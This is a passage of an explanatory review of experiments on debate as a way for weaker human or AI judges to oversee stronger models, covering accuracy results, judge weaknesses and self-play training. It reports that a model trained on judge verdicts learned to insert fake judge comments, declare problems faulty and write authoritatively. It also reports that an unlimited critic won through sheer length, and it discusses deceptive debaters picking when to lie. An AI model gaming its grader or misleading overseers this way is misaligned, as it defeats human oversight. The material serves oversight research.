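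The researchers recruited 30 people as judges, trained them, and kept the 21 who agreed most with the others and explained their verdicts well. In the test phase, these judges gave 953 verdicts on 47 questions. AI models judged the same questions.

| Hidden-text experiment | No help | One consultant | Two debaters |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, human experts and judges | about 50% | 74% | 84% |
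| Same study, GPT-4 as expert, human judges | about 50% | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues, human judges | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues, AI judges | 48% | 54% | 76% |

This time, debate also beat consultancy when the debaters were AIs. Letting judges question the debaters between rounds made no difference to accuracy, which surprised the researchers. Judges were also somewhat underconfident after debates. They were at least 75% confident in their verdicts on 65% of the questions, and they were right on 94% of those.

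The paper's title refers to a second experiment, in which only AI models judged. The researchers made 20 debaters of varying skill from four language models and ranked them in a tournament with Elo ratings, the system used in chess. If two debaters have ratings *E*₁ and *E*₂, the first should win with probability

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_2 - E_1)/400}}$$

Each debater got one rating for arguing the right answer and another for arguing the wrong one. When two copies of a model debate each other, the judge's accuracy depends on the gap between these ratings. A gap of 200 points gives an accuracy of 76%, and with no gap, accuracy is no better than chance. Khan and colleagues found that the gap was wider for more persuasive debaters, so judges were more often right. Judges were less accurate with more persuasive consultants, because persuasiveness helped consultants more when they argued for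 the wrong answer.

This supports the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, at least for these stories and models. But picking the best of 16 drafts is mild optimisation, and a model trained over many thousands of debates could find tricks that no ordinary draft contains.

The AI judges also had weaknesses that a debater could exploit. They favored longer arguments, and they sometimes accepted quotations that the software had marked as unverified. GPT-4-Turbo sometimes changed its verdict when the two answers swapped places, even when its confidence was above 98%. Extra rounds did not improve the judging, and GPT-3.5-Turbo judged worse after the second round. Taking the majority of three verdicts from GPT-4-Turbo removed about a fifth of its errors.

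### What the quotations contribute

In the experiment by Khan and colleagues, people's accuracy rose by 18 points with a single consultant and by another 10 when the consultant faced an opponent. Much of their gain therefore came from having access to someone who could quote the text. The AI judges gained 28 points in total, 22 of them from adding the opponent.

Khan and colleagues also tried debates with only quotations, only arguments, or both. GPT-4-Turbo judged best with quotations alone and worst with arguments alone, because free prose made it easier for the dishonest side to mislead. They ran this comparison only with AI judges, but the result fits Parrish and colleagues' finding that people judged best when they saw excerpts and no arguments.

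The amount of quotation can't be the whole explanation, though. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, human consultants quoted more per round than human debaters (402 characters against 362) and revealed more of the story over a whole session (5.8% against 3.5%), yet judges did worse with consultants. An opponent seems to improve the selection of evidence. A consultant defending a wrong answer can quote at length and leave out the one passage that matters, whereas in a debate the other side has a strong incentive to quote it. An honest debater can also use less evidence, because the judge can take the opponent's silence as a sign that a claim is sound.

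On this reading, the hidden-text experiments show that debate is a good way to search a document that the judge can trust but hasn't read. That is useful because many oversight tasks involve program code, logs or published data. The experiments don't show how well debate works where no such record exists. Khan and colleagues concede that without verified quotations, the dishonest side could invent another version of the story and the judge couldn't tell. They also point out that a strong model may know things that it can't cite.

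### Judges who already have an opinion

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested debate on claims about COVID-19, a subject on which people have strong views, unlike a science-fiction story they haven't read. Judges with strong and differing beliefs, some mainstream and some sceptical, assessed 121 claims that experts had checked against scientific articles. They had the help of either a debate or a consultant. Debate improved the judges' accuracy, although Carro and colleagues note that the gains were smaller than in their own experiment, where judges started from a lower level.

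Prior beliefs also matter when an AI system argues unopposed. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports experiments in which AI systems tried to persuade people of true and false claims. Falsehoods were as persuasive as the truth to people who were unsure. They were relatively less persuasive to people who were already confident of the truth, but few people were. Only 21% of initial answers came with at least 90% confidence, and 45% of those were wrong. The truth also had a smaller advantage when the persuader was an AI system than when it was a person, perhaps because the AI systems were more persuasive in general. If so, a lone AI adviser will become more dangerous as models improve. The experiments do not show how much an opponent would help.

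### Debate without a hidden text

Carro and colleagues ran debates without a source text. They recruited about 690 people and kept 507, after removing those who failed an attention check or finished too quickly and some others to balance the groups. The researchers wrote ten pairs of statements, one true and one false, for each of ten topics in science and technology, such as nuclear fusion, exascale computing and images of black holes. In each debate, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued over one pair for three rounds, with up to 100 words a turn. Each participant read one debate and was not allowed to look anything up.

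For the topic of supersonic aircraft, participants first said whether they believed such aircraft exist. They then chose between two statements about the United States in the 1970s: the true one, that the country banned supersonic passenger flights, and the false one, that it paid for exploratory research and then abandoned the idea as unworkable. In the debate, the honest copy brings up Concorde, which entered commercial service in 1976. The other replies, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist." The reader can't check either claim and has to decide which account is more believable.

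Among the 92 people who answered the same question before and after reading a debate, 19 went from wrong to right and 4 from right to wrong, which raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among the 80 who questioned a consultant, 16 went from wrong to right and 18 from right to wrong.

By these counts, consultancy corrected 16 of 39 wrong answers (41%) and debate corrected 19 of 54 (35%), so debate was no better at correcting mistakes. The procedures differed much more on answers that were right to begin with. Consultancy overturned 18 of 41 (44%), while debate overturned only four of 38 (11%). Half the consultants were arguing for the false statement, and many people seem to have accepted whichever side they heard. Average confidence also rose, from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale with a consultant and from 58 to 68 with a debate.

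The starting figure of 41.3% is worse than guessing. The researchers wrote the false statements to be plausible, and 45 of the 92 people held a false general belief about the topic, such as that supersonic aircraft don't exist. Only nine of these 45 chose the true statement before the debate. Afterward 20 did, which is still less than half. The debate group also happened to start ten points below the consultancy group, so it had more mistakes to correct.

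Two other groups in the study read a debate on their own before discussing it, which gives two more measurements of the same effect. Accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% among 127 people in one group and from 50.5% to 54.3% among 105 in the other. Across all 324 readers, it rose from 48.5% to 58.6%, a gain of about 10 points, with a rough 95% interval of 5 to 16. The much-quoted gain of 16 points is the largest of the three, and 10 is probably closer to the true effect. The interval is too narrow because it treats the answers as independent, although they come from only ten topics.

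The evidence that debate beats consultancy is weaker than the evidence that it helps. Final accuracy was 57.6% with debate and 48.8% with consultancy, but the interval for the difference runs from roughly −6 to +24 points. The case for debate over consultancy therefore depends on how people changed their minds, which differed more clearly between the two methods.

Carro and colleagues also tested whether people learn something more general from a debate. After reading about the supersonic ban, for example, a participant might have to say whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. The 89 people in this condition were right 58.4% of the time, with a 95% interval of 49% to 67%. Accuracy in the main condition was similar, at 57.6%, and the researchers take this as a sign that the benefit carries over to related questions. However, the result is also compatible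 with guessing.

The 10-point gain is encouraging because the debates included no verified evidence, so it can't have come from quotations. Most weaker AI models showed no comparable gain when they judged the same debates.

### Votes and discussion

One way to improve the accuracy of weak judges is to combine their votes. Carro and colleagues formed 72 artificial groups of three from people who had read the same debate. The majority was right in 43.1% of the groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. Weighting each vote by the voter's confidence raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%.

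The 65.3% is the highest human accuracy in the study, but it comes from counting the same individual verdicts in a different way, so it isn't separate evidence that debate works. It also amounts to only two more correct groups than the simple majority, 47 against 45. The majority result is about what one would expect from ordinary pooling. If three people are each right with probability *p*, independently of each other, their majority is right with probability

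$$3p^2 - 2p^3$$

For *p* = 0.586, the accuracy of all the debate readers together, this is 62.8%.

Talking about the debate made people more confident without clearly making them more accurate. In one condition, small groups discussed it in a chat room for three to ten minutes while a coordinator encouraged everyone to take part. Accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it, while average confidence rose from 66 to 71. In another condition, each person chatted with two AI models that argued for opposite statements. Accuracy went from 54.3% to 57.1%, which isn't a significant change, and confidence again rose by five points.

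This rise in confidence could do harm. In the same study, verdicts given with at least 75% confidence after a debate were right 74.0% of the time, compared with 61.3% for all verdicts. Confidence becomes a less useful sign of accuracy if discussion makes judges more confident without making them right more often. It seems better to collect the votes before any discussion.

### Assigned lies and untrained judges

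In all these experiments, the researchers decided who would defend the wrong answer, and AI models often defended it badly. Khan and colleagues found that their debaters tended to concede when assigned a wrong answer, and reduced the problem by adjusting the prompts and picking the most defensible wrong answer. Carro and colleagues required each debater to stick to one position, because a model trained to be truthful might otherwise drift towards its opponent's view. Debate looks more reliable when models argue badly for wrong answers than it would with a model that could lie well.

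A model that deceives of its own accord could also choose when to do it. A judge might catch nine lies out of ten when researchers spread them evenly over all questions, but miss almost every lie about statistics. A model that noticed this could lie only about statistics. Experiments with assigned answers measure average performance, and Carro and colleagues acknowledge that such experiments don't show how a judge would perform in the worst case.

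Using human debaters is one way around the problem, since people can lie well when they want to win. But the student debaters in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* may have missed dishonest strategies that a stronger system would find. The AI debaters that people judged in the two hidden-text experiments were GPT-4 models, which current systems surpassed long ago, so their successes and failures are both dated.

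Debate would probably look more reliable with better judges. People differ a lot in how well they judge. In the New York University experiment, the two best judges were right in all 36 debates between humans that they judged between them, and everyone in the better half was right at least 90% of the time. A developer could select and train such people, as Khan and colleagues did over several weeks. The participants in the study by Carro and colleagues had no practice and saw one debate each. They were right about 59% of the time, and experienced judges would likely do much better on the same material.

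Experienced judges would also face harder material than these experiments used. The QuALITY questions require no more than careful reading, and the statements about technology are difficult only because most people don't know the facts. A safety reviewer might have to follow a long chain of technical reasoning in which each step depends on the one before, and none of these experiments tested human judges on such reasoning.

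## Experiments with weaker AI judges

Many researchers use a language model in place of a human judge because it is cheaper and faster. Carro and colleagues collected more than 75,000 verdicts from AI models, about 150 times as many as they collected from people. The judge is usually a weaker model than the debaters, to simulate a person overseeing a future system that outperforms people.

Using weak models as stand-ins for human judges assumes that the two make similar mistakes, which is doubtful. Kenton and colleagues suspect that judging a debate is an unfamiliar task for models, because developers mostly train and test them on answering questions directly. Models' training data also covers most subjects, so they can often answer the question correctly before the debate starts. But the AI judge isn't a stand-in when a developer uses a weaker model's verdicts as the reward in training,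 as Google DeepMind did with Alice and Bob. In that case, experiments with AI judges test the actual procedure.

### Nine tasks in 2024

Kenton and colleagues ran the first broad comparison, with Gemini 1.5 Pro as both debater and consultant. The judges were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Pro itself, all now long out of date. Each of the nine tasks had 128 questions with two possible answers. Three tasks used a hidden text, five covered subjects such as school mathematics, logic and advanced science without one, and one combined text with images.

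Judges did better with debate than with consultancy on every task when the consultant argued for the wrong answer half the time. On tasks with a text hidden from the judge, debate also helped every judge except Gemma 7B, the weakest, do better than it did answering alone, although all four did better still when they could read the text themselves. On the five tasks without a hidden text, only GPT-3.5 clearly improved with debate compared with answering alone (p = 0.037). Gemma 7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro became less accurate, and Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no significant change. Kenton and colleagues consider GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro the most informative judges, since Gemma 7B was probably too weak to follow the debates and Gemini 1.5 Pro was judging copies of itself.

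They also read 24 debates in which Gemini 1.5 Pro gave the wrong verdict. Twelve were logic puzzles, where the judge gets a list of facts such as "Fae is a cat" and must say which of two chains of reasoning follows from them. In 11 of these, the judge made a logical error, often after the losing debater had correctly pointed out the flaw in the other side's argument. A better debater would not have helped much with these. The other twelve debates came from a set of questions that can lead models to repeat common falsehoods, and in six of them the question was ambiguous enough for the dishonest side to reinterpret it.

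Asking judges to reason step by step before ruling either made no difference or made their rulings worse. Kenton and colleagues suggest that weak judges then relied on their own reasoning and ignored the better reasoning in the debate.

In open consultancy, where the consultant chooses its answer, it chose the right one 84% of the time on the tasks without a hidden text. Judges believed it about equally often whether it was right or wrong, so training on their verdicts would reinforce its mistakes. In open debate, where an opponent has to attack the chosen answer, judges caught many more of the wrong answers but also rejected some right ones. Their overall accuracy was no better than in open consultancy.

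### Five pairings on code and logic

Elasky and colleagues studied whether a critic helps when the judge can already see the whole problem and the proposed answer. They compared proposer-critic debate with open consultancy, so neither format forced a model to argue for something it thought was false.

The experiments used 976 programming-competition problems and the 120 puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. A solution to a programming problem counts as correct if it passes hidden tests. Each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after an unstated rule changes them, and the solver has to produce the exact result of applying that rule to a new grid.

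| Debater and judge | Task | Debater solves alone | Judge solves alone | Macro-F1 gain over consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7% | 65.2% | 14.0 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 62.5% | 12.5% | 14.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Logic | 60.5% | 28.8% | 15.7 points |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7% | 59.0% | 1.4 points (not significant) |
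| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 points (not significant) |

The first gain shrinks to 7.3 points with a simpler judge prompt, and Elasky and colleagues consider that figure more reliable. They give a range of 7 to 16 points for the gains in the three successful pairings. In the other two pairings, the experiment could have missed a gain of up to about 3 to 5 points.

Most of the improvement over consultancy comes from fewer false acceptances. A consultant who explains an answer makes the judge more likely to accept it, whether or not it is correct. A critic can give the judge a specific reason to reject it, such as an input that makes the program fail or a grid that contradicts the proposed rule. In the three successful pairings, the false rejection rate stayed roughly the same. The critics' mistakes were mostly missed faults. They seldom invented faults, so judges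 who followed them rejected few correct answers.

Opus 4.5 was different because it rejected too many correct answers when it saw only the answer. Once it also saw the critic's opening statement, it accepted correct answers 33 percentage points more often and wrong ones 8.5 points more often, so the critic helped mainly by getting it to accept correct answers.

Adding a second consultant did not have the same effect as adding a critic. On the code problems, the second consultant changed macro-F1 by a non-significant 2.1 points for the larger Qwen pairing and lowered it by 5.6 points for the smaller one.

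### When a critic is useful

Elasky and colleagues propose that debate helps when the critic can tell right answers from wrong ones better than the judge can from the answer alone, and the judge checks the critic's claims instead of summarising them.

The first condition isn't met just because checking an answer is easier than finding one. Checking was easier in all five pairings, where the debater models solved 60% to 74% of the problems but classified 76% to 91% of answers correctly. In the two pairings where debate failed, however, the unaided judge could classify answers about as well as the critic.

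The best evidence for this condition comes from a test that changed the judge but kept the debates the same. Qwen3.5-122B, the same model as the critic, judged the transcripts from the larger Qwen pairing. With consultancy, its macro-F1 was 0.805, against 0.692 for the smaller judge. With debate, the two scored almost the same, 0.837 for the larger judge and 0.833 for the smaller. The gain from debate therefore fell from 14.0 points to 3.3. With the simpler prompt, it was 1.9 points and no longer significant.

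To test the second condition, Elasky and colleagues reviewed transcripts of correct verdicts and recorded how often the judge had worked through the problem itself. In the successful pairings, judges did so in 91% to 100% of the debates. For gpt-oss-20B, the share fell from 82% in consultancy to 31% in debate, and for Qwen3-4B it fell from 67% to 53%. When these two judges had a critic's opinion, they tended to report it without working through the problem themselves.

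But the successful judges may not have been checking much either, since a judge can work through an example and still end up agreeing with the critic. Their macro-F1 was within 3 points of the critic's, which would also happen if they simply copied the critic. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, June 2026) reported that Qwen3.5-35B had a recall of 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Some of this drop occurs because critics tend to be wrong on harder problems. Even so, it was larger than the drop for either of the judges that had failed to benefit, and the update acknowledges that the judges were probably "just rubber stamping".

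Copying the critic was a good policy in these experiments because the critic gave its honest opinion, but it would offer no protection against a deceptive critic. One reader of the update objected that the format was a "scaffolded grader", an ordinary marking system with an extra step, and said that oversight research needs to test the adversarial case. Elasky and colleagues agreed that their debates were not adversarial and said they planned to test a zero-sum version in training.

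The two conditions are only a hypothesis, as Elasky and colleagues say, because there were just five pairings. Both conditions held in three pairings and both failed in the other two, so the results can't show which one matters. The pairings that benefited also used the most capable models. In every pairing, the critic and judge came from the same model family, so they may have missed the same errors.

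### Mathematics and the choice of baseline

The June update added three pairings on competition mathematics. It reports macro-F1 for four versions of the procedure:

| Task and debater | Answer only | Consultancy | Answer and one critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
| Logic, Opus 4.6 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Code, Qwen3.5-122B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
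| Code, gpt-oss-120B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
| Code, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |
| Mathematics, Qwen3.5-122B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| Mathematics, gpt-oss-120B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Mathematics, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

Elasky and colleagues count five successes out of eight, because debate beats consultancy for two of the mathematics pairings. The results look less favourable if the baseline is a judge who sees only the answer. For gpt-oss on mathematics, debate adds nothing over this baseline, and it beats consultancy only because the consultant's explanation made the judge worse. For the larger Qwen pairing, the gain on mathematics falls from 15.5 points to about 5, and for the smaller one, full debate is 5 points worse than the baseline. The large gains on code and logic remain.

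Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues had already found that a consultant can do more harm than good. They tested 100 school mathematics problems with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and scored each procedure by a version of their agent score difference, the measure of how much a system gains by telling the truth. This version uses squared errors and simplifies to

$$2\,(p_T - p_F)$$

where $p_T$ and $p_F$ are the judge's probabilities for the true and the false answer, each when the system argues for it. The score can be at most 2. Debate scored between 1.37 and 1.42, and the judge alone scored 1.24. A single one-sided argument scored 1.23, but when the judge could also question the consultant, the score fell to between 0.28 and 0.37. The judge's questions apparently gave the consultant more chances to talk it round. The experiment was small, and the advantage of debate over the judge alone is modest.

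The choice of macro-F1 also affects how large the gains look. The same reader pointed out that this measure favours judges who accept and reject in more balanced proportions, even if they are guessing. If a share *r* of the answers is right and a judge accepts a share *p* of all answers at random, then

$$\text{macro-F1} = \frac{rp}{r+p} + \frac{(1-r)(1-p)}{(1-r)+(1-p)}$$

For the larger Qwen pairing on code, 73.7% of the answers were right, and the judge accepted 79.0% of all answers in debate and 86.4% in consultancy. Guessing at random with those acceptance rates would give macro-F1 scores of 0.498 and 0.487, so the judge's greater bias toward accepting answers in consultancy explains about 1 point of the 14-point gap between the two methods. In plain accuracy, debate beat consultancy by 2.5 to 10.9 points in the five successful pairings, a real improvement but smaller than the gain in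 macro-F1.

Another weakness of the mathematics results is that these benchmarks score only the final answer. Elasky and colleagues had described this problem a month earlier, when they left mathematics out of their main experiments. In a pilot debate, the critic approved a solution whose final answer was correct but which relied on a step that neither side had proved. The judge's acceptance of such a solution counts as a success, even though the debate missed a gap in the argument.

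Faulty marking can distort the results much more than this. In an earlier experiment on BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks, judges with debate accepted 90% of the answers marked wrong, compared with 30% without it. The cause was errors in the tests and instructions. For example, one task's instructions were to produce a series of dates including the first and last day, but the expected answer in its test was one day shorter, so correct programs were marked wrong. An audit found problems in 57% of the 1,140 tasks.

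### Why rebuttals added nothing

In the three successful pairings on code and logic, judges gave the same verdict in 94% to 99% of cases whether or not they saw the rebuttals. Kenton and colleagues also found no significant change when they cut debates from three rounds to one. If we only want a verdict, one answer and one critique seem to be enough, and they take less computation.

The tasks probably explain this. A critic can show that a program is wrong by giving one input on which it fails, and the proposer can do little to rebut that. The mathematical proofs about debate rely on many turns because they deal with arguments too long for one critique to settle, and these benchmarks contain few such arguments. Rebuttals could also matter in training, where a model may learn to use them better, but Elasky and colleagues did not test that.

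### AI judges on factual claims

Carro and colleagues also gave AI judges the kind of debate about technology, between copies of Claude Opus 4.5, that had helped people.

| Judge | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | Yes (p = 0.044) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | No |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | No |
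| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% | No (p = 0.068) |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes (p < 0.01) |

Two other small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, also lost accuracy, but not significantly. GPT-5.2's gain is about 11 more correct verdicts in 200 debates. Gemma's loss is much larger and leaves it no better than chance. A consultant also significantly lowered Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy, from 84.4% to 76.6%.

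In a second version, the researchers told each model to hold either a true or a false general belief about the topic. Debate often failed to shift the false belief. When given the false belief, Claude Sonnet 4 was right 13.1% of the time before the debate and 8.1% after it, while Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 3.5% to 20.2%. The prompt asked models both to stay in character and to change their minds if the reasons were strong enough, so these figures may partly reflect which instruction each model followed.

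### Why the results differ

Most of these AI judges already knew the answers, which partly explains the results. Carro and colleagues think the facts were probably in the models' training data, so a debate could add little and could talk the judges out of many right answers. In the experiment by Khan and colleagues, AI judges couldn't know the hidden story, and they gained a lot from debate. But starting accuracy doesn't explain why GPT-5.2 improved and Claude Sonnet 4 got worse from almost the same level, or why Gemma, which had the most room to improve, did worst.

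Carro and colleagues also suggest that debate works best when the judge is somewhat weaker than the debaters, but not much weaker. On this view, Claude Sonnet 4 was too close to the debater in ability and Gemma was too far below it. The 2024 results on tasks without a hidden text show a similar pattern, with losses for both the weakest and strongest judges. However, GPT-5.2 is, if anything, stronger than Claude Sonnet 4, so this explanation predicts that it should have gained less.

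The tasks also differ in how much the judge can check. A judge who doubts a program can work out what it does with the critic's input, but a judge who doubts that Concorde entered service in 1976 can rely only on memory. Even when a task can be checked, the judge must be able to do the checking. Gemini 1.5 Pro got simple logic puzzles wrong even when a debater had shown it the flaw.

The protocol probably matters most. In the debates on technology, one side always had to defend a falsehood, so every judge who started with the right answer heard a competent case against it. In the code and logic experiments, the critic could agree with the proposed answer, and adding the critic hardly ever made judges reject more right answers. The 2024 open debates fall between the two, because the opponent had to attack the chosen answer even when it was right, and judges gave up some right answers. If this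 explanation is correct, the most favourable results come from debates in which nobody was trying to mislead the judge. Repeating the code experiments with a critic that must always object could test it.

### A few checks can mislead

Letting a judge verify some of the claims can make its verdicts less accurate. In a small experiment posted on a forum in 2026, two copies of Llama 3.3 70B debated 106 questions about invented countries. Only the debaters had the countries' descriptions, but the judge could have another model check whether the text supported a particular claim. When the judge was also Llama 3.3 70B, the dishonest side won 1.9% of debates with no checks, 8.8% with one, 9.4% with two and 5.3% with five. It won none of the 39 debates in which the judge had twenty checks. A smaller judge, Llama 3 8B, was wrong in 18.6% of debates without checks and 26.1% with two.

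The larger judge's new mistakes came mainly from misleading answers by the checking model. For example, the judge asked whether a government had paid a penalty "without dispute". The text recorded the payment and didn't mention a dispute, but the checking model answered "no", which counted against the honest debater. The smaller judge more often confirmed a true but irrelevant claim by the dishonest side, then trusted that side on everything else. Better instructions for the checking model might prevent the first problem. The second could also affect human judges, since a dishonest debater can include true statements hoping the judge will check those.

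The 1.9% figure is suspiciously low for a judge that knew nothing about the countries. The dishonest debater was probably not very good at lying, and a few checks might be more valuable against a better liar.

### A growing capability gap

All these experiments involve judges only moderately weaker than the debaters. In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) studied how oversight changes as the gap widens, using four games: debate, the social deduction game Mafia, finding backdoors in code, and a wargame. According to Elasky and colleagues' summary, debate had the highest success rate for a given difference in Elo rating between the overseer and the overseen system, but success rates fell in every game as the overseen system became stronger.

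This is compatible with the finding that weaker judges can gain more from debate. The smaller Qwen judge gained more because it started lower, and an honest critic helped it reach the same level as the larger judge. But as the gap between judge and critic widens, the judge can check less for itself, and its verdict depends more on the critic being honest.

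## What happens when models are trained to win debates

In most of the experiments described so far, the AI debaters were ordinary language models not trained to win debates. A procedure that works with them may fail with models trained to win, because training makes a model do more of whatever the judge rewards.

Suppose a judge accepts 60% of a model's wrong answers that include the sentence "an expert has checked this" and 20% of those that don't. An untrained model might write that sentence in one wrong answer out of 100. The judge's false acceptance rate would then be 20.4%, and nobody testing the judge would notice a problem. Training rewards the model when the judge accepts its answers, so the model writes the sentence more often. Once every wrong answer includes it, the false acceptance rate is 60%, even though the judge hasn't changed.

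A critic could stop this by telling the judge that no expert has checked anything. But training also rewards the critic for winning, so it may find its own tricks for making the judge reject correct answers.

### Self-play, step by step

Self-play on a proposer-critic debate goes roughly like this:

1. In the role of Alice, the model writes several solutions to one problem.
2. In the role of Bob, it writes a critique of each solution.
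3. The judge votes on each solution after reading its critique, and Alice and Bob split the reward in proportion to the votes.
4. Training makes the solutions that earned more than the average for that problem more likely in future. On other problems, Bob writes several critiques of a single solution, and training does the same for his critiques.
5. The updated model starts again on new problems.

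The two rewards always add up to 1, which makes this a *constant-sum* game. Neither reward depends on the true answer. The judge is *frozen*, meaning that researchers never update its weights, so any blind spot it starts with remains throughout training. The method assumes that the two sides compete, which copies of one model might not do.

### Training on hidden texts

Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) were the first to show, in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, that training debaters can help the judge. They used the hidden-text setting and assigned each side an answer. They trained Llama 3 8B, a small open model, first on transcripts of debates by people and by GPT-4, and then by having it debate itself. At each turn, the model wrote two speeches for one side, a program continued the debate to the end from each, and training favoured the speech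 that left the judge more confident in that side.

The researchers used GPT-4-Turbo as the judge and trained it further on human verdicts, because the original version agreed with a lone consultant 72% of the time. After self-play, the debater won 67% of its debates against other versions of itself, up from 31%. The judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points. Training a consultant the same way made it more convincing but did not make the judge more accurate.

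After training, the debater quoted almost twice as much of the story as it had before. The consultant seemed to quote less, and 98% of the quotations in its second speech were repeated from its first. Debaters that did well with the trained judge also did well with GPT-4o, which was not used in training (a correlation of 0.98). For consultants the correlation was only 0.51, so they had probably learned tricks that worked mainly on the trained judge.

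It is less clear that the debaters had learned to refute each other. Arnesen and colleagues compared debate with three kinds of consultancy, averaging over different stages of training:

| What the judge reads | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant | 68% |
| Two opposing consultants, judged separately and averaged | 72% |
| Two opposing consultants, side by side | 75% |
| A debate | 77% |

Hearing both sides accounts for seven of the nine points between the first row and the last, even though neither consultant saw the other's argument. Debates with one turn, in which nobody could reply, did as well as debates with two.

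This experiment couldn't show whether debate training makes a model's own answers more accurate, because the researchers assigned the answers. A test of that would have to let the model choose what to claim.

### Google DeepMind's mathematics experiment

In the DeepMind study of August 2026, which introduced Alice and Bob, Kenton and colleagues trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on problems like those in the AIME, an American mathematics competition. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which could solve about 67% of the problems itself. The model in training started slightly below that level and soon overtook the judge.

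They compared three kinds of training. In the first, Alice wrote a solution and the judge ruled on it without a critic. This is reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), which works like RLHF except that a model does the scoring. The second added Bob as the critic. In the third, a program rewarded Alice for matching the known answer, which gives a rough upper limit for what a judge could achieve. The first two used the known answers only to measure progress.

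| Source of Alice's reward | Peak accuracy on new problems | Training runs |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% | 3 |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% | 4 |
| True answers | 77.3% | 1 |

Debate therefore made up 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the true answers:

$$\frac{74.7 - 72.6}{77.3 - 72.6} \approx 0.45$$

The 45% figure is rough because it depends on a single run with true answers, whose 95% interval extends down to 75.9%. At that value, debate would have closed about 65% of the gap. Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.87% probability that debate has the higher peak, but they concede that this is overconfident because it treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

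### Why a stable judge matters more than the peak

The 2-point difference understates the critic's benefit. Without a critic, accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell, while the reward kept rising. The researchers could see the peak only because they had the true answers. A developer who needs debate doesn't have those answers, so they would see only the rising reward and have no reason to stop training. With a critic, accuracy levelled off after about 40% of the training and stayed there, so the developer wouldn't have to guess when to stop.

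The judge's verdicts show the same pattern. Their Matthews correlation coefficient, which measures how well they match the truth, fell steadily without a critic and stayed level for much longer with one. Kenton and colleagues suspect that this also explains the higher peak, since Alice can keep learning mathematics as long as mathematics is what earns her reward.

Without Bob, Alice learned to insert comments written as if by the judge or an opponent. About 90% of her answers contained such comments after 30% of the training, and nearly all did after 60%. She also declared problems faulty and wrote in a more authoritative tone. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

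These tricks carry over easily to new problems because a judge who falls for impersonation will probably fall for it every time, whatever the problem. A method for solving one geometry problem may not help with the next. When the researchers cut the training set to a fifth of its size, the model trained on true answers did much better on the problems it had practised than on new ones. This gap was much smaller for the model trained on the judge's verdicts.

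Other attempts to protect the judge without a critic made things worse. Asking the judge to choose the better of two solutions led to faster hacking, and making Alice write in short numbered steps lowered her peak accuracy.

The researchers also told Alice to give wrong answers. At first she did, and once wrote "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer" in text the judge could read. Training soon overrode the instruction, and her accuracy recovered to about the usual peak. As Kenton and colleagues say, this is a mild test. An instruction in a prompt is much easier to train away than a goal the model acquired in earlier training, and Alice had no reason to protect it.

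### Why the critic needed a word limit

The results above come from runs that limited Bob to 50, 100 or 150 words. In early experiments without a limit, his critiques kept getting longer, and he won on almost every problem because the judge tended to believe whoever wrote more. Kenton and colleagues report that Alice's accuracy then collapsed. They think debate training will produce this kind of judge hacking unless the rules restrict the players.

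Bob has an advantage because he sees Alice's solution before he writes, whereas she has to prepare for any possible objection. This holds Alice to a stricter standard, which is partly intended. But a word limit cuts short honest explanations as well as bluster, and some subtle errors can't be explained in 150 words.

Even within the limit, Bob didn't become an honest critic. The usual prompt told him to confirm correct solutions, and early in training he often did. By the end he rarely conceded, whichever prompt he had. Some of his objections were about steps Alice had skipped. Others were quibbles, such as whether the problem was about real or complex numbers, and these seldom won him a majority of the votes.

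DeepMind's researchers accept this because they plan to discard Bob after training and use only Alice's first answer. They think Bob may even lie, as long as his attacks push Alice towards correct solutions. That seems right, but it means nobody should read a critique from such a model as its honest opinion.

A further experiment suggests that the judge limits Bob's performance more than his own ability does. The researchers kept Alice's solutions fixed and rewarded Bob according to the true answers. Bob learned to classify solutions reasonably well when rewarded for doing so, but improved only slowly when rewarded for getting the judge to reach the right verdict. The judge may have been too resistant to changing its verdict, or its votes too noisy for Bob to learn from.

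### An extra round for a weaker judge

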